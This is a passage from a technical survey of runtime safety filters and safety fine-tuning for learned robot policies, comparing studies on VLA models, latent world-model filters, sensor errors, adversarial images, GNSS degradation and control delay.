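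However, training cannot fully replace the missing information. Without the filter, that policy reached 76% in the second setting, compared with 86% for a policy trained with no barrier. A policy given the same training but a simulated camera that followed the ball reached 90%, also without the filter. Yang, Li and Ames suspect that the training was teaching the fixed-camera policy to react to details it could not see.

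Limited computing power is the weakest of the three reasons, because a designer who can measure the state well enough will usually find a filter that is fast enough. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a G1's learned filter had to run on an external graphics card. But the Go2 ran its filter on board, and Chuang and colleagues' filter added less than 2 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer. Morton and colleagues' filter ran faster than the policy's 50 cycles per second on a small computer of the kind robots carry, and exceeded 1,000 cycles per second on a desktop while handling more than 300 constraints.

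### What small trial counts can show

The table gives the range of true rates that is compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming that the trials are independent.

| Result | Observed rate | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| G1 dodges a ball, 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| Filtered Go2 plays safely, 17 of 20 | 85% | 62–97% |
| Operator stops TWIST2 without CoFiT, 5 of 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
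| Operator stops TWIST2 with CoFiT, 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Hand drops object without filter, 16 of 1,200 | 1.3% | 0.8–2.2% |
| Hand drops object with filter, 4 of 1,200 | 0.3% | 0.1–0.9% |

Ten trials can reveal a large difference in operator stops. If CoFiT had no effect on them, a split as uneven as five to none would occur only about 3% of the time. But ten trials are too few to show that stops are rare, because a robot that needs an operator in one trial out of five would still complete ten in a row without help about 11% of the time.

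The filter in the robot hand study almost certainly reduces drops, but even there the true reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 94%, because the estimate is based on only 20 drops in total.

Ten reaches towards the same basketball also measure only how consistently one policy handles one motion, and more repetitions would not show what happens beside a staircase or a child. For someone choosing between a filter and training, the most useful results may be failures that simulation did not predict, such as the chop that exceeded its limit only on the real robot, and a single trial is enough to find one.

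## Studies of large pretrained robot policies

Engineers could fine-tune the humanoid trackers of the previous section in simulation with the safety filter switched on. That is harder with a VLA model, which has to follow many different instructions using camera images. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes how engineers take a model that has learned from images and text, then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. Some add a stage in which the model learns from ratings of its behaviour, as chatbots do, but collecting ratings from physical runs is expensive, and unsafe exploration can break something.

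Many large policies are *diffusion policies* or close relatives, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into actions that resemble the demonstrations. They usually produce a *chunk* of several actions at once. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran a policy that planned 16 actions, executed six and then took new images. At 33 milliseconds per action, the robot followed each plan for about 0.2 seconds. If a filter changes one action in a chunk, the later actions start from a different position than the one they were planned for.

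The hazards are also harder to define. Most barrier functions in earlier sections measure a distance, but a robot cannot tell from a simple distance whether it is about to spill a drink. A robot that opens a parcel has to cut the tape but not the cable underneath. If it carries metal past a battery, the metal can cause a short circuit only when it is close to both terminals.

### What to do after rejecting an action

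Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the battery hazard with an unmodified VLA model, OpenVLA-7B, in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. Their tests use LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In the main test, the arm carries an object past two terminals 50 mm apart, and an episode counts as hazardous if the object comes within 20 mm of both at once. The filter predicts the object's position over the next three control steps and rejects the action if the object would come too close.

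The study compared a precise rule, which rejects actions only when the object is close to both terminals, with a cruder one, which rejects them when it is close to either. With a 5 mm margin, 31.2% of episodes were hazardous under the precise rule and 8.0% under the crude one. With a margin of 20 mm for the precise rule and 10 mm for the crude one, both rates fell to 1.6%, and task success was about the same. Describing the hazard accurately brought little benefit here because an object that approaches both terminals usually gets close to one of them first, so the crude rule catches the same episodes if its margin is wide enough.

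The robot's response to a rejection mattered much more. The table shows results for the precise rule with a 20 mm margin, over 192 matched episodes per row.

| Response to a rejected action | Task success | Hazardous episodes | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold position | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest sufficient correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
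| First acceptable action from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

When the filter held position by removing the commanded movement, it had to intervene in a fifth of all steps, probably because the policy kept proposing the same movement, as in the deadlocks described earlier. The smallest correction, which resembles a CBF filter, barely affected the task, but half of the hazardous episodes remained. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the object staying near the edge of the forbidden region, where repeated movement can take it across. The list in the last row has the same problem because it starts with actions close to the policy's own.

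The filter's margin in this test was 20 mm, exactly the distance at which an episode counts as hazardous, so a small correction that stops at the margin leaves no room for error. Cao and colleagues did not report how the filter would perform with a wider margin, although their comparison of the two rules shows how much the margin can matter. The experiment supports retreating over small corrections only at this setting.

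The filter also worked in unfamiliar layouts. The battery was in a new place in every episode, and the margins were fixed in advance. Combining both rules with a retreat reduced hazardous episodes from 11.5% to 0.5%, while task success fell from 75.5% to 70.3%. A different policy carrying a bowl had a hazard rate of 9.4% without a filter. Retreating lowered it to between 3.1% and 6.2%, depending on the rule, but the smallest correction did not lower it.

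A contact sensor would not have been an adequate substitute, because two thirds of the hazardous episodes in one set of tests involved no contact with any object. However, the simulation does not model electricity, and the filter received the exact shape and position of the terminals and the object.

### Why a correction can take a policy into unfamiliar states

The errors of a policy trained by imitation tend to grow once it leaves the demonstrated states, and a filter's correction can push it out of those states. Suppose that in every demonstration, the gripper approaches a box through the same 10 cm wide corridor. A person reaches across, and a CBF filter moves the gripper 20 cm to the side. The gripper is safe there, but the next camera image is unlike any in the training data, so the policy's whole next chunk of actions may be wrong.

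Römer and colleagues avoid this with a filter that changes only the robot's speed. Their *path-consistent* filter, PACS, works as follows:

1. Turn the policy's chunk into a path and calculate the fastest smooth motion along it that the robot can execute.
2. Calculate all the space the robot might occupy if it continued briefly and then braked along the path, and all the space a person could reach in that time.
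3. If the two do not overlap, continue.
4. Otherwise, brake along the path, using the last braking motion that passed the check.

The filter uses the fallback simulation described in the section on runtime filters, with a fallback that stays on the intended path. For tasks that involve touching a person, it also permits contact if the robot's energy is below an injury threshold. A safety check takes 0.20 milliseconds on average, so the filter can run 1,000 times per second.

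Braking must not create an unfamiliar situation either. On the real robot, the policy therefore receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are the same whether the arm is stopped at a position or moving through it.

In simulation, Römer and colleagues added a moving ball to three manipulation tasks and ran each method 100 times per task. With a CBF filter, the policy completed 4% of the runs on average. With PACS, it completed 69% when PACS ruled out contact during motion and 72% when PACS limited the energy of contact. With the same motion planning but the safety checks off, it completed 70%, so braking barely changed the completion rate. With a conventional controller and no safety checks, it completed 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint movements.

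On a real arm sorting blocks next to a person, the policy succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with PACS and 43% of 30 runs with a CBF filter. Across three tasks and two policies, success averaged 80% with PACS and 79% without a filter. No run with PACS broke a safety rule, while every run without it did. A violation does not mean that the robot hit someone, because the rules are strict: in the sorting task, for example, the robot must already have stopped whenever contact is possible. In the feeding task, the measured runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

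PACS supports stopping and waiting for an obstacle to clear, while the battery study supports retreating from it. The difference comes from the obstacles. A person's hand usually moves away, so a robot that waits can finish its task, but battery terminals don't move, so a robot that only brakes would wait forever. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. The battery results also show that moving the arm off its path does not always make a policy fail. Task success with retreating was only 2.1 percentage points lower than without a filter, possibly because the detours were short and rare.

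### Filters for hazards that cameras can recognise

Both filters need the positions of the dangerous objects. To prevent a spill, an engineer would also need to model how the contents of a bag move. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace that model with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict the results of an action. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts the next latent state from z and the action.

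People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) is trained on these labels to output negative values for failures. A reinforcement learning algorithm then approximates the safety value V of a reachability filter, using ℓ(z) as the margin and the world model instead of the robot.

The classifier recognises candy that is already on the table. V is also negative in earlier states where a spill has become unavoidable. In a simulated test where the robot knocked over two blocks, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, while V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. At runtime, the filter works like other reachability filters, except that the world model predicts the next state.

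Nakamura and colleagues tested a filter on an arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the filter on 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. They then applied it to a policy that had learned, from demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time. A better policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter did not interfere with that policy.

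Nakamura and colleagues also compared their latent filter with a CMDP-based safety critic in a simulated task where the arm had to lift a block from between two others. The unfiltered policy knocked over a block in 36% of 50 runs, compared with 20% for the latent filter and 28% for the CMDP critic. When they halved the critic's risk threshold to make it more cautious, failures fell only to 22%, and the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

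The Skittles filter still worked with bags of a different colour and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the world model could recognise these as bags but could not predict how they would behave.

### When the world model is wrong

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how such errors can defeat the filter. They trained a world model for a simulated car on data in which the car never entered a dangerous region. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it produced images in which the car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would approve the action.

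Their remedy, UNISafe, uses the same idea as Dyna-SAuR in the simulation experiments. If several networks disagree too much about the next latent state, the filter treats that state as unfamiliar and therefore as a failure. They tested it from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
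|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar states only, no failure data | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but one run in five still failed. It also overrode the policy in more than a third of the steps. Its uncertainty threshold comes with a statistical guarantee that the filter will rarely flag familiar situations as unfamiliar, but this does not limit how often the robot fails. Seo and colleagues also point out that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar.

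Sometimes the camera does not record what matters for safety, such as temperature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20. That filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

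The filter needed thermal images only during training. When its world model was trained to predict them from ordinary images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. However, it could not measure the temperature well, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and Kim and colleagues adjusted the filters to miss about 12% of spills. A filter with only a camera and one that also had a touch sensor each let the full bottle spill in 7 of 50 trials. The camera-only filter made up for the missing information by being more cautious, which, as usual, led to more unnecessary overrides. It allowed the robot to tilt an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

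Nakamura and colleagues' filter also needs retraining for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many possible constraints. During operation, a user can supply an example image of what to avoid, and the filter treats states with a similar latent representation as failures. A calibrated threshold determines how similar they have to be.

### Safety fine-tuning for VLA models

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations does not reliably make a VLA model safe. Fan and colleagues found that π0-FAST, a VLA model fine-tuned this way, stayed within all safety limits in 94.0% of runs on one set of short tasks but in only 42.5% on a set of longer ones. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another benchmark, fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles improved task performance but left collision rates high. Raising the number of demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task reduced collisions but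 did not eliminate them.

*SafeVLA* (2025) treats the fine-tuning of a vision-language-action (VLA) model as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A successor, *ShieldVLA* (2026), argues that the Lagrangian penalties common in such methods often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It also points out that camera data do not come with a safety cost for every step.

ShieldVLA applies the idea behind latent filters during training. A critic learns from images to approximate the reachability value. The policy is trained to improve task performance where the critic rates the robot as safe, and to recover near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the robot's behaviour against a written list of criteria, which avoids labelling by hand. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA had a 57% lower cumulative safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage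 points higher. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can achieve more than SafeVLA did. But the measure is again an average cost, which can hide rare accidents.

*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the danger of exploring on a real robot by fine-tuning the policy inside a world model that generates video. It estimates task progress from the predicted images and collision risk from the latent state. But if the world model has the kind of error that Seo and colleagues found, the policy could learn that a dangerous action is safe, and without a filter nothing would correct it later.

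### Filters and training on the same benchmark

Several of these methods use SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. The obstacles are either close to the target object or in the arm's path.

Hu and colleagues' method, AEGIS, puts a CBF filter around an unchanged VLA model. The filter needs the obstacle's shape and position, which AEGIS gets from images. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the most critical obstacle, an object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. The filter encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

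They also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and both ellipsoids enclose everything they should. The second condition may not hold, because the software discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's measured points to remove noise. On a long object, such as a pan with a handle, some of those points could be part of the object. The proof also covers only the gripper and one obstacle, so the arm's elbow could still knock something over.

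*DetAug* (2026) compared AEGIS with methods that change the training data. DetAug augments the demonstrated trajectories without knowing where the obstacles will be. It completed the task without a collision in 52.2% of runs, more than 20 percentage points above the next best method. AEGIS and another runtime method, CAPE, avoided collisions more reliably than they completed tasks. Their runs often timed out because the policy could not find a way around the obstacle.

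This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that AEGIS improves task success, but the experiments differ. Hu and colleagues used π0.5, a large VLA model, while *DetAug* used a policy that receives exact positions from the simulator, and the two policies may respond differently to a filter's corrections. Hu and colleagues also count a run as successful if the robot completes the task after a collision, whereas the 52.2% includes only collision-free runs. *DetAug* also left out part of the benchmark because every method scored close to zero there. The comparison suggests that a filter alone is not enough if the policy has never learned to take a detour. Training on detours helps, but the robot still has collisions.

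A third option is to apply the constraint while the policy generates its actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this for π0.5, using obstacle positions from the simulator. The policy can then adapt a whole chunk of actions to the obstacle rather than just one. Römer and colleagues caution that most earlier methods of this kind either lacked hard guarantees or were too slow for real-time control of complex robots.

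### Is a learned filter independent of the policy?

A second safety component helps most if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 of 100 tasks and the filter misses 2% of dangerous actions. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through in 1 of 5,000 tasks. If both overlook the same obstacles, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100, the same as with no filter.

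*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question. In its simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block that is visible only in the camera images. The latent state of the planner's world model turned out not to represent the block. If two scenes have the same latent state, a filter that reads only this state must make the same decision in both, however much it is trained, even if an action is safe in one and causes a collision in the other.

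They compared three filters. One reads the planner's latent state. Another reads the latent state of a similar world model that was also trained to predict safety. The last has its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels. They used *conformal calibration* to set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. For each filter, they took one dangerous action from each of 598 new episodes, ranked the actions by the filter's risk score and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A further dangerous action is equally likely to land in any of the 599 places in the ranking, so it has an 11/599 chance, or 1.8%, of falling below the threshold and being accepted.

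| Filter reads | All dangerous actions accepted | Dangerous actions due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the one that shared the planner's latent state missed 15.3% of the dangers involving the block. The planner cannot detect these dangers either. The calibration does not reveal this problem because most of the dangerous actions involved walls, which the filter handles well. The guarantee also applies only to random actions like those in the calibration data, and a planner's proposals may be dangerous in different ways.

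With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. However, 6% of its runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters, probably in part because those filters stopped the ball so often. All three filters were trained on the same recorded episodes, so in this maze a separate encoder with its own training objective was enough to remove most of the shared blind spot. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, so the result may not hold for a VLA model in a kitchen.

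Training the filter on different data from the policy also helps. The Skittles policy was trained only on sealed bags, while its filter learned from 150 spills, so the filter had information about spills that the policy lacked. In Seo and colleagues' block experiment, a filter trained only on successful demonstrations, the kind of data that most policies learn from, failed in 28% of runs, compared with 20% for UNISafe. But if the policy and the filter are both trained only on Skittles bags, neither has data on M&M's bags, and using separate networks does not solve that.

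Some filters depend on the policy by design. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one that uses the policy's *attention*, the weights that determine which parts of the image influence its output. This takes little extra computation and helps the filter distinguish the target from obstacles. But if the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter may treat that object as the target and allow the arm to touch it. AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model, which is more independent of the policy, although two models trained on similar images may still fail to detect the same things.

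Zhong, Liu and Wang, who work for a robotics company, limit the role of the learned model in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026). Their learned world model ranks candidate actions by progress and risk, but a conventional geometric check removes any candidate that breaks a limit, whatever its rank. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the ranking raised task success by 7 percentage points over the geometric check alone. The learned model still missed 14% of collisions, so they do not rely on it for any guarantee. The geometric check correctly models the arm and its joint limits but includes nothing about rice, wax or candy, so the robot still depends on the learned model for those hazards.

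## Stress tests with faulty sensors, wrong models and attacks

A runtime filter can allow a dangerous action even when its calculations are correct. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall, but its sensors read 0.7 m. A CBF filter with α = 2 per second limits the approach speed to α times the measured distance, so it allows 1.4 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. If the reading stays 0.2 m too high, the robot can hit the wall at 0.4 m/s.

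A late reading has the same effect. If the robot approaches at 1 m/s and the reading is 0.2 s old, the reported distance is again 0.2 m too large.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest possible error from every reading. With a bound of 0.2 m, the filter allows the correct 1.0 m/s in this example. But if the sensor correctly reports 0.5 m, the filter allows only 0.6 m/s, and the robot can never get closer than 0.2 m to the wall.

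### Filters that allow for a wrong position

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several better remedies on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle. The table shows results from 1,000 flights per filter, all at the same error level. In a simpler version of the test, that level meant position errors of up to 0.3 m. Without a filter, 81.9% of the flights ended in a violation.

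| Filter | Allowance for errors | Unsafe flights | Time-outs | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | None | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, low setting | Fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, high setting | Fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | Adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | One action for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
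| DMR-CBF | Worst case for part of the condition | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

A filter designed to be robust can therefore still allow almost as many accidents as an ordinary one. The Duality CBF avoids this by requiring an action that is safe in every state the robot might be in, but such an action may not exist. For example, if the robot could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of an obstacle's centre, the better direction to steer depends on which side it is on. In the simpler test, the Duality CBF was slow to get around the obstacle.

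Rober and colleagues propose two filters. One, the DMR-CBF, splits the CBF condition in two. For the part that does not depend on the action, it takes the worst case over all possible states. It calculates the effect of the action only at the estimated state, so it can commit to one side. The filter is provably safe only if an additional check confirms that this simplification did not compromise safety. The other filter, the NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster but has no safety guarantee.

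They also tested the NMR-CBF on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Its onboard sensors underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten runs with a standard CBF and in none of ten with the NMR-CBF. If the filters were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The researchers had set the filter's error bound to cover both errors, but outside a laboratory somebody has to choose this bound without knowing the true error.

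### Deceptive camera images

An attacker can cause larger errors than ordinary testing reveals. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulated an aircraft that taxis along a runway and estimates its position from camera images with a neural network. Small changes to the images distorted the estimate enough for the aircraft to leave the runway. This attack breaks the assumption that similar images produce similar estimates. An ordinary filter would use the same estimate as the controller, so it could not correct the error.

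GUARDIAN runs a neural network verifier during operation. It calculates the range of positions the network could output if each pixel in the received image changed by up to a stated amount. A reachability filter then searches for an action that is safe throughout this range. Under the same attack, the aircraft stayed on the runway. The calculation took 0.032 s, within the 0.1 s control cycle.

The proof holds only for attacks within the stated limit and for systems with a single control input, such as the aircraft's steering. When Rober and colleagues tried GUARDIAN on a robot that could steer around an obstacle in two dimensions, it often timed out without choosing a side, and some runs ended in collisions.

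### Small aircraft with degraded satellite navigation

Both methods correct the policy's actions. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) asked whether correcting the policy's observations would be better. In their simulation, about 65 delivery drones per episode fly along routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone's policy chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counts as a near mid-air collision. The policy learned with accurate positions, and they did not retrain it.

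The drones calculate their positions from satellite signals and broadcast them to each other. In the tests, each drone receives the observation

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ,

where s is the true state, ξ is a false state and R is the severity of the degradation. The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 m in each position coordinate and 2 m/s in speed. It makes the drones appear further apart, or closing more slowly, than they are. At R = 0.5, a position can be wrong by 30 m in each coordinate.

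The true R is unknown in flight, so the designer assumes a maximum, R_max. Both methods then calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the observation. With R_max = 0.7, each drone's position could be wrong by 42 m, so two drones might be 84 m closer than they appear.

The *action filter* applies a discrete-time CBF condition to this worst case. Its barrier function combines the distance between two drones with their closing speed. If the proposed action fails the condition, the filter picks the closest action that passes. The *observation filter* gives the worst-case situation to the policy and executes the action it chooses. Nothing checks that action, so this is not a runtime safety filter in the usual sense.

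The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. With R_max = 1, it overrode nearly every decision when degradation was mild, yet near collisions were as common as before. At least one action almost always met the condition, so a lack of permitted actions was not the cause. Zongo and Wei explain the result by noting that the condition covers only the next second, while the policy had learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, and the overrides interrupted them. When they gave closing speed the highest weight they tried, the filter made the drones less safe.

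The observation filter worked much better. The table shows near collisions per episode with R_max = 0.7, over 100 episodes per setting.

| Severity R | Without filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the severity levels, the rate fell about 90%, from 0.24 to 0.02, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m.

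With accurate positions, however, the observation filter increased near collisions from two to eight in 100 episodes. A difference this large could arise by chance about one time in nine, but it fits the rest of the data, since R_max = 1 also made the drones less safe when positions were accurate. R_max = 0.1 was too low to give much protection once R reached 0.25. The drones also slow down earlier and more often than necessary. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that this can lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones the airspace can handle, but did not measure either effect.

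These results do not show that CBF filters are generally ineffective, because Zongo and Wei designed their barrier function by hand and applied it to a finished policy with only three actions. They note that an action filter can still offer a proof that does not depend on the policy, which an observation filter cannot. Their tests also assume that each drone's heading is accurate, because it comes from magnetic and inertial sensors. An attacker who also falsified the heading could make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

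### Training a policy on false observations

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with adversarial training. The policy first learns from accurate observations. In a second phase, the algorithm replaces some of these with false observations, chosen within fixed limits to be the worst for the drone according to the critic. Two additional terms encourage the policy to act the same way on true and false observations and to stay close to the original policy.

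With accurate positions, the new policy was about as safe as the original. The original kept near collisions close to zero until about 25% of observations were false, and the new one until about 35%. When 95% were false, the original had about 18 near collisions per episode and the new one about 5. These numbers are not comparable with those in the table above, because R is the probability that an observation is false here, but the severity of a continuous error in the table.

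The study also proves that the expected loss of return is at most

γRQ√(2B) / (1 − γ),

where Q is the largest possible size of the return and B measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between true and false observations (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, the limit is 4.9Q. Two returns can never differ by more than 2Q, so the bound provides no information in this case.

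The training assumes that errors in successive seconds are independent. A real attacker can instead move the reported position slowly and consistently away from the true one. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink under such an attack.

Zongo and Wei conjecture that adversarial training and observation filtering complement each other, since the filter would reveal hidden danger and the training would improve the policy's response to it. They did not test this, and the two methods could also interfere. The false observations used in training generally make traffic look more dangerous than it is, and the policy learns to act as if it had received the true observation. The filter also makes traffic look more dangerous, but it works only if the policy responds with more caution. A policy that has learned to ignore such changes might also ignore those made by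 the filter. An experiment to test this would need to compare the original and adversarially trained policies, each with and without the filter, under the same attack.

### Decisions that arrive too late

Many simulators pause while the policy computes, which hides the delay that occurs on a physical robot, where motion continues during computation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the delay and its variation on the robot, then reproducing both in simulation.

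In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Magar (2026) tested how delay combines with an unfamiliar camera angle. They ran the VLA model π0.5 without a safety filter in 4,000 simulated episodes of tabletop tasks. They counted a violation when the robot moved an object not involved in the task by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the tabletop with more than 150 N of force. The accompanying table gives the share of episodes with a violation.

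| Camera | No delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position used in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 21.5 + 8.0 − 4.5 = 25%. The measured rate was 33.5 points higher. Liu and Magar explain this by saying that both problems use up the same safety margin. For example, if the gripper has 5 cm to spare and each problem moves it 3 cm off course, neither causes a collision alone but both together do. A 200 ms delay already added 16.5 points beyond the sum of the separate effects, and the model takes longer than that, 221 ms, to compute each plan on a consumer graphics card. Testing the unfamiliar camera view and the delay separately would miss most of this danger.

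Safety filters can add delay. The predictive filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026) needed about 200 to 400 ms per cycle to choose footholds for a Go2. A separate policy running 50 times per second kept the robot stable between updates, but at 1 m/s a robot travels up to 0.4 m before the new footholds arrive. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the version that best preserved task performance took more than four times the available 50 ms. The simulation paused while the filter computed, so those results do not show how it would perform on a physical robot. A simpler version that switches directly to the safe action took about 43 ms.

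*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) compensates for delay by applying the safety condition to the state the robot will be in when the command takes effect. If the robot is 0.7 m from a wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s, the filter should use a distance of 0.5 m. This requires a good model and an accurate estimate of the delay.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

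Crowded surroundings can leave a filter with no permitted action even if its sensors work perfectly. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, placed a simulated G1 humanoid among 5, 15 or 30 obstacles. With a CBF filter, the robot was in collision for 0, 35 and 106 time steps respectively. Some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", though the researchers did not count how often.

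The best filter also depended on the test. The CBF filter had the fewest collision steps with 15 obstacles, but a sliding-mode filter did better with 30. A filter that pushes the robot away from obstacles did badly when distance readings were noisy but had the fewest collisions when they were delayed. A filter's result in one test is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under a different fault. The study covers a single task, so it cannot establish a general ranking.

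Designers have to decide what the robot does when the filter finds no solution. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a remotely controlled G1 humanoid that operates wall-mounted switches, with a CBF filter that keeps its tool away from the neighbouring switch. If the filter finds no acceptable command, the arm holds its position. The robot never operated the wrong switch in 12 rounds. Holding still makes sense for an arm near a fixed cabinet, but not for a robot in the path of a moving vehicle.

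The alternative is to relax the constraints. In the earlier corridor example, two people approached the robot from opposite sides at 1 m/s, but neither gap could safely shrink faster than 0.5 m/s. Suppose a trolley replaces one person, and the designer weights the squared violation nine times as heavily for the remaining person as for the trolley. The robot then moves away from the person at 0.4 m/s, so the gap to the person shrinks at 0.6 m/s and the gap to the trolley at 1.4 m/s. This solution violates both constraints, and the weights determine which collision is more likely. Zhang and colleagues, whose filter also treats harm as a penalty, found that the robot was safe only if the maximum weight on harm was large enough, although halving their chosen value made little difference.

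### Wrong models and unfamiliar surroundings

A filter can also fail because its model leaves out a physical limit. A CBF filter that considers only distance, with α = 2, lets a robot 1.5 m from a wall drive toward it at 3 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², the robot needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) combines a CBF with a simulated braking manoeuvre to prevent this. The filter checks the distance to obstacles in 120 directions at 20 future moments and merges the checks into one condition. The researchers trained a simulated Go2 with this filter on five obstacle maps, then compared it with other methods in three unfamiliar layouts. The first had more obstacles, the second narrower passages, and the third different shapes and even tighter gaps. Every method ran with its filter on, except SAC, which had none. The table shows the share of runs that ended in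 a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall.

| Method | Training maps | First layout | Second layout | Third layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a filter | – | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| CBF-RL | 9.3% | 25.2% | 36.6% | 53.6% |
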